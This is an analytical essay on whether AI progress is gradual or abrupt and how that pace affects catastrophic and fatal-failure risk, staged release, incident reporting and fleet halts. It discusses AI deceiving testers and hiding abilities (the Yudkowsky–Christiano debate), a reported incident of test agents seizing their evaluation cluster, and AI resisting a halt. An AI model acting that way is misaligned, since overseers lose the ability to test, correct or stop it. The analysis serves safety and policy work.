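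Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* raises the more basic objection that estimates of human extinction from AI, unlike most other quantitative forecasts, do not come from any validated model, and that putting a number on an intuition makes it look more rigorous than it is. The essay supports forecasting in general, and one of its authors advises the expert panel. The objection is weaker for an event that kills 50 people, because forecasters can start from the known frequency of blackouts, crashes and industrial accidents, though they still have to guess how much AI will change it.

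Carpenter and colleagues warn that past frequencies can also mislead. A broad question like the panel's partly avoids this problem, because forecasters can allow for causes they can't name, but nobody can tell whether they allowed enough for them.

The next few years will probably not settle whether 4% a year is right. At that rate, there is about an 80% chance of no qualifying event between mid-2026 and the end of 2031. At 1% a year, the chance is about 95%. Someone who initially considered the two rates equally likely would be only 54% confident in the lower one if no event happened by then, and about 79% confident in the higher one if at least one did.

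## Whether AI progress has been gradual or abrupt

The expert panel estimated that the risk of a global AI catastrophe by 2050 was five times higher under rapid progress than under slow progress. But rapid progress is not necessarily abrupt. Something that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year, but if it has done so for several years, people can predict next year's level fairly well. Progress is abrupt when it breaks from such a trend, with many years' worth of growth at the earlier rate happening in one step.

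A smooth trend can also look like a sudden acceleration. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. Anthropic's rising share of the total made the total grow faster, even if neither company's own growth sped up.

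### Capability, reliability, deployment and effects

Four things can change gradually or abruptly: capability (what a model can do at its best), reliability (how consistently it does it), deployment (how widely people use it and how much they let it control), and effects (what happens as a result). They often change at different speeds. In the agent study by Rabanser and colleagues, for example, accuracy rose much faster than reliability.

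A small gain in capability can have a sudden effect. Willison (2026), a programmer, wrote that two models released in late 2025 were only incrementally better than earlier ones, yet they made many much harder coding problems solvable. Deployment can lag far behind capability. A RAND report, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), cites a survey of AI researchers whose median estimate for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. Their median estimate for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to adopt the machines, was 2116. Differences in wording can shift such estimates by 10 to 15 years, far less than this 69-year gap.

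### Jumps in older technologies

The research group AI Impacts examined 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the speed of crossing the Atlantic, to find out how common abrupt progress is. The researchers extended each earlier trend as a straight line or an exponential curve, then measured how many years ahead of that projection each new development came (Grace, 2020, *Discontinuous progress in history*).

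For example, the power of explosives relative to the same weight of TNT rose from 0.5 to 2 over about a thousand years, doubling every 500 years. The first nuclear weapons reached about 4,500, which is 11 more doublings, or roughly 5,600 years of progress at the old rate. Grace (2015) gave a similar figure of 6,000 years in an earlier article.

The group found ten events that were clearly more than 100 years ahead of the trend and five that were clearly 10 to 100 years ahead. Another 48 appeared to depart from their trends, but the earlier data were too noisy or covered too short a period to be sure. The result can depend heavily on which curve is fitted to the earlier data. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead if ship size had been growing linearly or exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if it had already been growing hyperbolically, which is faster than exponential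 growth.

About a third of the trends had at least one clear jump equal to more than a century of progress. That share is at best an upper limit for technology in general, because the researchers chose many of the trends after people suggested them as likely examples of jumps. The only two AI trends in the study, chess and image recognition, had no substantial jumps, but both mostly predate language models.

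Some jumps came from steady progress that crossed a threshold. Aeroplanes gradually became faster and flew further, but they could not set a record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles. In 1919, two pilots crossed nonstop, travelling about four times as fast as the best ocean liners. The Atlantic record jumped, but people following aircraft speed and range could have predicted it.

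### Do abilities emerge suddenly?

A similar disagreement arose over language models. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues argued that some abilities appear only in larger models and cannot be predicted from the scores of smaller ones. On some arithmetic tasks, for instance, models scored close to zero until they reached a certain size, then improved steeply.

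Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring method creates much of this effect. Suppose a model gets credit for a ten-digit answer only if every digit is right. If its errors are independent, a model that gets 60% of digits right will get 0.6% of answers right, one that gets 80% will get 11%, and one that gets 95% will get 60%. Steady improvement in digits therefore looks like a sudden jump in correct answers. More than 92% of the apparent emergent abilities in a large collection of tests occurred under two scoring rules, and the jumps largely disappeared when the researchers gave partial credit.

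Later work found that scoring methods do not fully explain abrupt gains. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024) compared models by their loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. On some tests, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain level, even when the scoring gave partial credit.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, makes a similar case in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The company's loss measure fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for its latest models, which have powerful new abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity. Pachocki writes that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which level. However, thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the measure hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the models became much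 better at reasoning. A smooth or flat loss curve is therefore weak evidence about what a model can do.

The scoring argument is more reassuring for forecasters than for users. Forecasters can track accuracy on individual digits, but users who need the whole answer still see the model go from useless to useful quite quickly.

### The length of tasks AI can complete

The best-known trend in AI capability comes from METR, which measures the length of tasks, in human working time, that models can complete with a 50% success rate. Infobae's *La revolución de los modelos de lenguaje pone a prueba los límites* (2025) reported METR's finding that this length was doubling about every seven months. Growth then sped up. According to *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025), the length rose from about 40 minutes to over two hours between January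 and August 2025, which implies a doubling in less than five months.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, covers longer and more open-ended work. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase a year. The trend has become steeper without an obvious break.

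Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 2026 may have been the closest thing to an abrupt jump. *over eight months of progress in two analyzing the mythos* estimated that it raised the task length from about 12 hours to 87 in two months. This estimate was converted from scores on a different index. It may be too high, since METR later estimated a task length of about a work week for even newer models. Even if the estimate is right, the jump equaled less than a year of progress at the earlier rate.

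AI Impacts' measure is too coarse for such a fast trend, though. At one doubling every 3.6 months, a ten-year jump would multiply task length by about ten billion. A model that could do a week's work would become able to do a task as long as five million human careers. Even a one-year jump, from one week to ten weeks, would greatly change what people could hand over to a machine.

The trend also depends on the kind of task. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train models most easily on work that a computer can check, such as code and mathematics, so progress on those tasks may be a poor guide to progress on work that requires judgement.

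### The evidence from late 2026

Google DeepMind's October report looks like the clearest evidence of gradual progress. According to the Russian site iXBT's *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), the report's index of 92 tests improved by 0.118 points a month after 1 April 2026, compared with 0.091 before. This 30% increase is not statistically significant, so the data fit both a steady trend and a modest acceleration. The Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more investment and computing power.

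At the end of November, DeepMind's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, attributed the company's faster recent progress to AI that helps improve AI, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026). The October report deserves more weight than his statement because it measured the pace of progress, though later models may have changed that pace.

Change was faster in the figures from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The share of research tasks that agents completed unaided rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Figures from two dates are not enough to tell whether the rise was smooth or came with one new model. OpenAI also warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents.

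We can roughly estimate both capability and reliability from these four percentages. For the estimate below, we treat the two groups as three-hour and six-hour tasks and fit the kind of curve METR uses, in which the odds of success fall by a constant factor each time the task length doubles.

| Success rate | Task length in March | Task length in October | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | About 54 minutes | About 2 hours 20 minutes | 2.6-fold |
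| 80% | About 13 minutes | About 17 minutes | 1.3-fold |

The 80% figures are especially uncertain because they lie far outside the data, but they suggest that agents became able to attempt much longer tasks without becoming reliable at them. This fits Naam's objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of real tasks OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time has grown much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's trend predict.

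The strongest evidence of acceleration comes from Anthropic, which gave METR access to internal data. Since October 2025, the company's benchmark scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributes perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI's help with research. But the scores cover easily checked tasks, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also lacks most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it, so outsiders cannot check METR's explanation.

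This acceleration has steepened the trend without a sudden jump. thezvi observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see a single step at Mythos, but that the unreleased models show a faster trend. Steady progress can look abrupt to outsiders when a company releases only some of its models.

Progress looks most abrupt in mathematics. An OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, as The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday* reported in September 2026. The AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Prize Problem, followed two months later. People had solved only one of the seven in the previous 25 years. At that rate, two more would have taken about 50 years, so the advance would count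 as a moderate jump by AI Impacts' method, though a rate based on one success is very uncertain.

However, a famous problem is either solved or unsolved, so progress on it stays hidden until the end, as with the Atlantic speed record. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl had reported in 2025 that the best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard problems, had risen from about 10% to 25% that year. The proofs abruptly changed what AI contributed to mathematics, but they do not show that the underlying capability changed as abruptly.

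### Could AI research by AI cause a jump?

The mathematician I. J. Good argued in the 1960s that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design better machines, which would design better ones still. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later described a "fast takeoff" as one lasting minutes, hours or days, and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote of a takeoff lasting weeks or less.

AI that helps with AI research would accelerate progress only if each improvement sped up research by more than the next one became harder to find. If one generation of AI took 12 months to develop and each later one took half as long as the one before, every later generation would arrive within the following year. If each generation doubled the speed of research but the next required twice as much research, every generation would still take 12 months.

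Pachocki thinks a "step change" is possible in research on training the basic model. OpenAI's mathematical results came one after another once the company upgraded to a model with a loss of about 0.76, and Pachocki believes a similar run of discoveries could begin in AI research as early as 2027. METR found no convincing evidence of a major bottleneck in the next year, but it has little confidence in that conclusion.

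OpenAI also acknowledges that limits on computing power and tasks that are hard to automate could slow progress, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). If AI did 80% of the research work instantly and people still did the other 20% at the old speed, research would be only five times as fast. Even a brilliant idea for training a model needs an experiment, which may occupy thousands of chips for weeks.

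*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) makes the most general argument that testing limits speed. In Luuk's model, a researcher picks the best available idea with probability β and otherwise picks at random. If a share r of the ideas would work, the chance of picking a useful one is β + (1 − β)r. A researcher with β = 0.9 can therefore progress at most nine times as fast as one with β = 0.1, however hard the problem. If half of the ideas would work, the first researcher is only about 1.7 times as fast.

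The limit of nine follows from assuming that intelligence affects only the choice of idea. A more capable AI might also invent a quicker test or run a thousand tests at once. Luuk accepts that the argument is weaker for purely digital work, which includes much AI research. Computing power and human decisions are therefore more plausible constraints on AI research than physical experiments. Because AI has so far mostly assisted human researchers, the doubling at Anthropic does not show how fast research would go without them.

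### Do robots follow software?

Physical limits apply much more strongly to robots. Developers could train language models on text that people had already written, but far fewer recordings exist of how a cup feels as it begins to slip from a robot's hand. A robot takes an hour to collect an hour of such data. Simulators can supply more, but they may misrepresent friction, soft objects or how people move.

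Factories also take time to build robots. The number of industrial robots in the United States grew by about 6% a year from 2019 to 2024. Worldwide shipments of professional service robots grew by 24% in 2025. At that rate they would double in a little over three years, while the task length METR measures doubles in less than four months.

Some progress in software does carry over to robots. Google built its Gemini Robotics models on its general-purpose models. Better language models can therefore help robots understand instructions and plan, but they help less with perception, the source of most errors in *Humanity's First Exam*.

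Forecasters seem to expect robots to catch up soon. Sarma and colleagues note that some forecasts of human-level AI have shortened from about 50 years to about five, even under definitions that include robotic tasks. Use of a physical system can grow quickly once it works well enough to sell, as it has with driverless cars. Waymo's total driverless mileage grew nearly fivefold in the 17 months to June 2026, as the company added cars and cities.

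A new model could still change robots abruptly. Building a million robots takes years, but a software update could give a million existing robots a new ability overnight, if they had suitable sensors, hands and processors. Most of today's factory arms repeat programmed movements and would gain little from such an update. Robots designed to run learned models could gain much more, but companies are only beginning to sell them in large numbers.

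## How the pace of progress changes the risk of fatal failures

A software update that gives a million robots a new ability could also give all of them the same new fault. If abilities arrive in small steps, people may find each fault while it can still do little harm. This is the main reason to expect gradual progress to be safer, but it depends on several conditions that often don't hold.

### The argument from warning events

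The argument assumes that small failures come before large ones and resemble them, that people notice the small failures, and that they make repairs before many more machines are in use.

Small failures often come before fatal ones. Several Waymo taxis had driven onto flooded roads before the company recalled nearly its whole fleet, and none of its known fatal crashes involved a flood. We can expect this pattern when a fault affects one machine at a time and only occasionally does serious harm.

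Small failures don't always resemble large ones, though. The software fault behind the overdoses at Tyler also existed in the older Therac-20. Interlocks on that machine protected patients, so the fault only blew fuses, which gave nobody a reason to worry about radiation.

People can miss a failure because someone handled it well. The crew who saved a Lion Air 737 MAX the day before it crashed did not report the stall warning or the switches they had used. With AI, it may be even harder to know what to look for. *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* describes the failure modes of even the most advanced models as unpredictable, not widely appreciated and hard to fix.

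Repairs can also come late or fail. Waymo's taxis kept passing stopped school buses after a recall meant to prevent it. If use triples every year, exposure grows by about 73% during a repair that takes six months.

All four premises must hold for the same fault. If each held for 80% of faults, independently of the others, all four would hold for only 41%. The argument is therefore strongest for frequent, visible faults in machines whose numbers grow slowly, and weakest for rare faults in a large fleet.

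### The first critical try

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky argues that people must make a sufficiently powerful AI safe on the "first critical try", meaning the first time it is capable of killing everyone. Engineers normally get a difficult technology right by failing many times, but a failure at this point might leave nobody to learn from it.

People can study weaker systems beforehand, but Yudkowsky expects many of the worst problems not to appear in them. His main example is an AI that behaves well to deceive its testers. Only a capable system could do this, and it could pass every test. Developers have to train an AI in conditions where its mistakes are harmless, then hope that its good behaviour carries over to conditions where mistakes are deadly. A fix that works at one level of capability may fail at the next.

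Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped invent the training method behind ChatGPT, replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He accepts that there is a first critical try but thinks people can learn a great deal before it. For example, researchers can study deception in models too weak to do much damage. He also expects no sudden leap from safe to dangerous systems, because developers keep training as capability rises. An AI that hid its abilities would do badly in training, which rewards impressive work, so developers would probably see slightly weaker versions of a dangerous ability first.

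Christiano nevertheless concedes that companies can build valuable products without solving the problem. A car maker loses customers if its brakes fail, but an AI that would become dangerous only at a higher level of capability can sell well until it reaches that level.

Christiano's expectation of early signs comes from an argument he made in 2018. As Sarma and colleagues explain, he defined a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, so even a "slow" takeoff would be extraordinarily fast. Christiano reasoned that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one that has almost as large an effect, so AI would already have visibly changed the world by the time the most dangerous systems arrived.

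Yudkowsky answered this argument in a published discussion (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He agrees that every system has some forerunner, but doubts that the forerunner will give a useful warning. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, it was almost able to do so. The attacks of 11 September 2001 happened without an attack a year earlier that killed a tenth as many people. An AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing would have a reason to wait until it could hide everything before acting, so a small gain in ability could completely change its behaviour.

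Much of this dispute is about concealment and humanity having no second try, which matter only for an AI that acts against its operators and can overpower them. In an ordinary malfunction, such as a brake failure, the fault isn't deliberately hidden during inspections or timed for the right opportunity, and investigators can examine the car after a crash.

Yudkowsky's point about forerunners applies to ordinary malfunctions. For example, a power network can lose several lines without cutting anyone off, then collapse when it loses one more. The difficulty of carrying good behaviour over from safe conditions to dangerous ones also applies, since a robot that has practised only in a simulator may behave differently near a child. Some ordinary accidents are also too severe to be an acceptable way to learn. If a plant controller's first serious failure kills 1,000 people, engineers can correct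 the fault in the next plant, but a regulator should have required that the first one never fail that way. The FAA's rule for catastrophic failures follows the same logic.

Whether people can recover from a failure is also central to the wider public debate. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down arguments about AI risk from a long-running podcast. The AI researchers Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, agreed about what AI can do now and that human extinction would be unacceptable. They disagreed about how fast AI would become more capable and whether people could recover from its failures. Society can nearly always recover from ordinary malfunctions, so the pace of progress mainly affects how many people die before it does.

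Christiano believes in early signs, but he is not optimistic. In September 2026 he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within a year and 15% within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). By November he was calling the three-year risk high, although he stresses that such numbers are subjective opinions. Over two months he had also raised his estimate of the chance that AI progress will keep accelerating, from a half to about two-thirds, using data in which he has little confidence.

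An apparent warning event for loss of control has already occurred. According to *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computer cluster running their evaluation. Christiano thinks the incident followed nearly the same course as an attempted takeover, except that the agents did not treat people as obstacles or aim for full control. In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*, he describes the harm from this and similar incidents as very small, but warns that much more powerful systems could do irreversible harm. The incident supports his claim that warning signs come early, but it doesn't show whether companies will act on them.

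### Safer machines and more deaths

Suppose ordinary malfunctions of AI-controlled machines kill ten people this year, the machines' use triples every year, and their failure rate halves every year. Deaths will then grow by half each year (3 × ½ = 1.5). After five years, the failure rate will be 32 times lower, but malfunctions will kill about 76 people a year. To keep deaths level, the failure rate would have to fall by two-thirds every year. This growth in use is realistic, since Waymo's total driverless mileage has recently grown about that fast.

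Use and reliability can each change gradually or abruptly. The table gives total deaths over the next five years for each combination. Abrupt here means that use or the failure rate reaches its fifth-year level in the first year and stays there.

| | Use triples every year | Use jumps in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate halves every year | 198 deaths | 2,354 deaths |
| Failure rate drops in the first year | 113 deaths | 380 deaths |

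Sudden deployment can be very dangerous even when capability grows smoothly, because most of the machines arrive before the improvements do. This combination produces the worst result. An abrupt gain in reliability saves lives whether deployment is gradual or sudden.

If their use jumps, the machines do more than three times as much work over the five years, so the right-hand column isn't all loss. The benefit depends on what that work replaces. About 36,600 people died on American roads in 2025. If driverless cars were half as deadly as human drivers and covered a tenth of the miles, they would kill about 1,800 people a year and save about 1,800 others. An abrupt advance that made such cars available a year sooner would save those lives a year sooner, even though deaths caused by driverless cars would rise steeply.

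The use of AI and robots can increase suddenly even when their capabilities do not. A robot may improve slowly for years until it is good enough or cheap enough to sell, and then thousands of companies may buy it at once. An operator can also increase the danger overnight, without a new machine or model, by letting the existing model act without approval. Software can spread especially fast. Sarma and colleagues note that ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch.

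The effect on an economy can look just as sudden. *a slow takeoff might still look fast* separates the part of the economy that AI drives from the rest, and points out that the AI part may have no major effect until shortly before it transforms the whole. If the AI part started at 0.1% of the size of the rest and tripled every year while the rest stayed the same, it would reach 2.7% after three years and 24% after five. A safety regulator who waited for AI to become important in the economic statistics would have very little time left.

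### One faulty update in two fleets

Suppose an update to driverless cars contains a fault that causes one death per 10 million miles, about nine times the death rate on American roads. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week, as Waymo's does, would have its first death after about two and a half weeks on average. A fleet that drives 400 million miles a week, which is still only about 0.6% of American driving, would have its first after about four hours and would average 40 deaths a week until somebody fixed the fault.

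The warning comes sooner in the large fleet, but the company has to recognise it. A normally working fleet of that size, half as deadly as human drivers, would still have about two deaths a week, so one death on the first afternoon would look like bad luck.

The company could instead send the update to 1% of the large fleet for eight weeks. Those cars would drive 32 million miles, and if the update had the fault, there would be about a 96% chance of at least one death. A death would stand out, because a version without the fault would cause only about 0.2 deaths over that distance. If the company took a week after the first death to find the fault and withdraw the update, releasing it to every car at once would kill about 41 people. The staged release would kill about three on average, which includes the 4% chance that the trial misses the fault.

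Smaller steps in capability do not necessarily reduce the total risk. Ten small updates that each have a 1% chance of such a fault carry as much total risk as one large update with a 10% chance. Either way, the company should expect about four deaths if it releases updates to the whole fleet at once and 0.3 if it releases them in stages.

Small steps are safer only if their faults are milder or easier to trace, or if engineers use what they learn from one step to improve the next. These conditions will often hold. When two versions differ in only one respect, for example, engineers know where to look for the cause of a fault. But ten eight-week trials in a row would take about a year and a half, and the length of the tasks AI can complete has been doubling in less than four months, so a company could easily decide to skip some of the trials.

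### What old accident rates are worth after a jump

Abrupt progress also makes past accident rates a poorer guide to the safety of a new version. In the earlier calculation for driverless cars, an assessor who was 99% sure that a new version was no worse than the last needed 19 million further miles, while one who was only 80% sure needed 170 million. At Waymo's current pace, those distances would take five weeks and ten months respectively. After a large change in the software, even 80% confidence would be hard to justify.

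When progress is gradual, analysts can use both the latest failure rate and its trend to predict future failures. If a machine's failure rate has halved every year for five years, a similar fall next year is a reasonable guess. After a sudden jump in progress, both the rate and the trend may be wrong. If they overstate the risk, regulators could delay a machine that is already much safer than the one it would replace.

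When a machine gets a new model, the people who work with it also have to relearn where it fails. A hospital's staff may know that its software often misreads blurred scans, and check those scans by hand. If a new model reads blurred scans well but makes mistakes with children's bones, staff who still check only the blurred scans will miss those mistakes. The new model could make fewer errors overall and still harm more people, because the staff would miss more of them. People will also give a more capable model new jobs, for which it has no safety record.

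Even without sudden jumps, AI can progress too fast for accident statistics to show whether each version is safe. *davidson on takeoff speeds* discusses researcher Tom Davidson's model, in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them. Waymo would need all three years at its present pace to show that a single version of its software was no deadlier than the national average, if its cars had two fatal crashes in that time.

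### Will people and organisations set the pace?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI capability to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organisational change will do more to determine how fast society changes. In their example, AI may well find new drugs faster, but clinical trials will still take years unless people find better ways to test drugs. If they are right, exposure to dangerous AI systems will grow only as fast as hospitals, utilities and regulators change, leaving more time to respond to warning events.

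Kapoor and colleagues don't think every delay is worthwhile, and they criticise resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. They also want to make resilience, society's ability to withstand failures and recover from them, central to AI safety. That makes sense under either pace of progress, because resilience can help even when nobody foresaw the cause of a failure, as a hospital's backup generator does in a blackout.

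In an earlier, fuller essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI use in safety-critical work lags far behind what is technically possible, largely for safety reasons. One of their examples is a tool from the medical software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. Such failures give hospitals good reason to adopt AI slowly, but hospitals were already using this tool when outside researchers found the problem, so organisations do not always move slowly enough.

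Competition could also shorten testing. Owain Evans, who directs the research group Truthful AI, warns in BetaKit's *The Hinton Lectures return as AI’s safety cracks widen* that companies racing to release products and "cutting corners" will get worse outcomes. Users face similar pressure. Christiano sees risks in not using AI when other companies and countries do, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). For instance, an army that keeps a human check on its air defences may fear losing to one that removed the check to save a few seconds.

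Some evidence suggests that safety work is falling behind, but it does not show that competition is the cause. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the infrastructure for responsible AI is growing more slowly than the use of AI. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute took six hours to find a way around the safeguards that keep OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from helping with cyberattacks. OpenAI says it fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version. Those safeguards concern misuse rather than accidents, but an outside check on a braking system would have the same weakness if it covered only an earlier version.

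Kapoor and colleagues are probably right about machines that need factories, buyers and official approval. Their argument is weaker for updates to machines already in use, which a company can send out in a day, and for workers who start consulting a chatbot without asking anyone. A control room can come to depend on AI this way before its managers have decided to adopt it.

### Staged release, incident reports and halting a fleet

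Safety depends on how fast AI capability grows relative to people's ability to control it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, call the difference the capability–control gap. Smooth progress can widen this gap if control improves more slowly. But there is no common unit for measuring capability and control, and a wider gap may still be safe if existing safeguards have enough margin. Staged release, incident reporting and the power to halt a fleet can increase control over ordinary malfunctions.

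Staged release works well when progress is gradual, because much of the evidence about the old version still applies and each trial can be fairly short. After an abrupt change, the trials need to be longer, or the machine needs tighter limits on its speed, strength or authority. The company has to choose the conditions of each trial as well as the number of machines, because a trial during eight dry weeks doesn't show how a machine will perform in a flood. Some faults appear only when many machines are in use, such as hundreds of taxis taking the same side street, so expanding from 1% of the fleet to 10% and then to half is safer than updating the whole fleet at once.

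Incident reporting depends more on gradual progress. Aviation learned from decades of reports partly because an aircraft type stays in service for many years, so a lesson from one flight applies to thousands of later ones. A report about an AI model may be out of date within months. Reports about people and procedures stay useful longer. For example, a report that technicians keep reaching into robots without cutting the power would still be useful after the robots' AI model is replaced.

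Companies also have to report accidents faster as fleets grow. With the faulty update described above, a company that reported its accidents monthly would have fewer than two deaths to report from the small fleet and about 170 from the large one. Sarma and colleagues similarly argue that yearly assessments of AI capabilities would be too infrequent if progress is very fast.

The power to halt a fleet is the most useful of the three after an abrupt change, because it works before anyone understands the fault. If the company stopped the large fleet within a day of the first death, it would expect about six more deaths. If it stopped the fleet within an hour, it would expect fewer than one. But somebody has to be willing to use this power, and the FAA did not ground the 737 MAX after the first crash, although it could have.

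A rule agreed in advance would make hesitation less likely. Suppose the large fleet had to stop after three deaths in one day. If a healthy fleet averaged 2.2 deaths a week, chance alone would trigger the rule about once every eight months. The faulty update would have a 92% chance of triggering it on the first day. A smaller fleet would need a rule based on less serious events, such as airbag deployments, because it would rarely have three deaths in a day.

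Stopping can be dangerous, as it was when Apollo Go's taxis stood still on freeways in Wuhan. A two-legged robot may fall over, and a model that balances a power grid can't simply switch off. Such systems therefore need a safe fallback, such as the nearest parking space, the previous version of the software, or a trained person who takes over. Companies that adopt AI abruptly may lay off those people or let their skills fade before they know whether the new system works.

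None of these measures is reliable against an AI that acts against its operators. Such an AI could behave well during a staged release, leave no incidents to report and resist a halt. According to Infobae, Christiano defines a takeover as a situation in which even the US president could not stop the AI systems. He therefore thinks companies should probably slow down now, until they and governments have the security and risk management needed to stop later.
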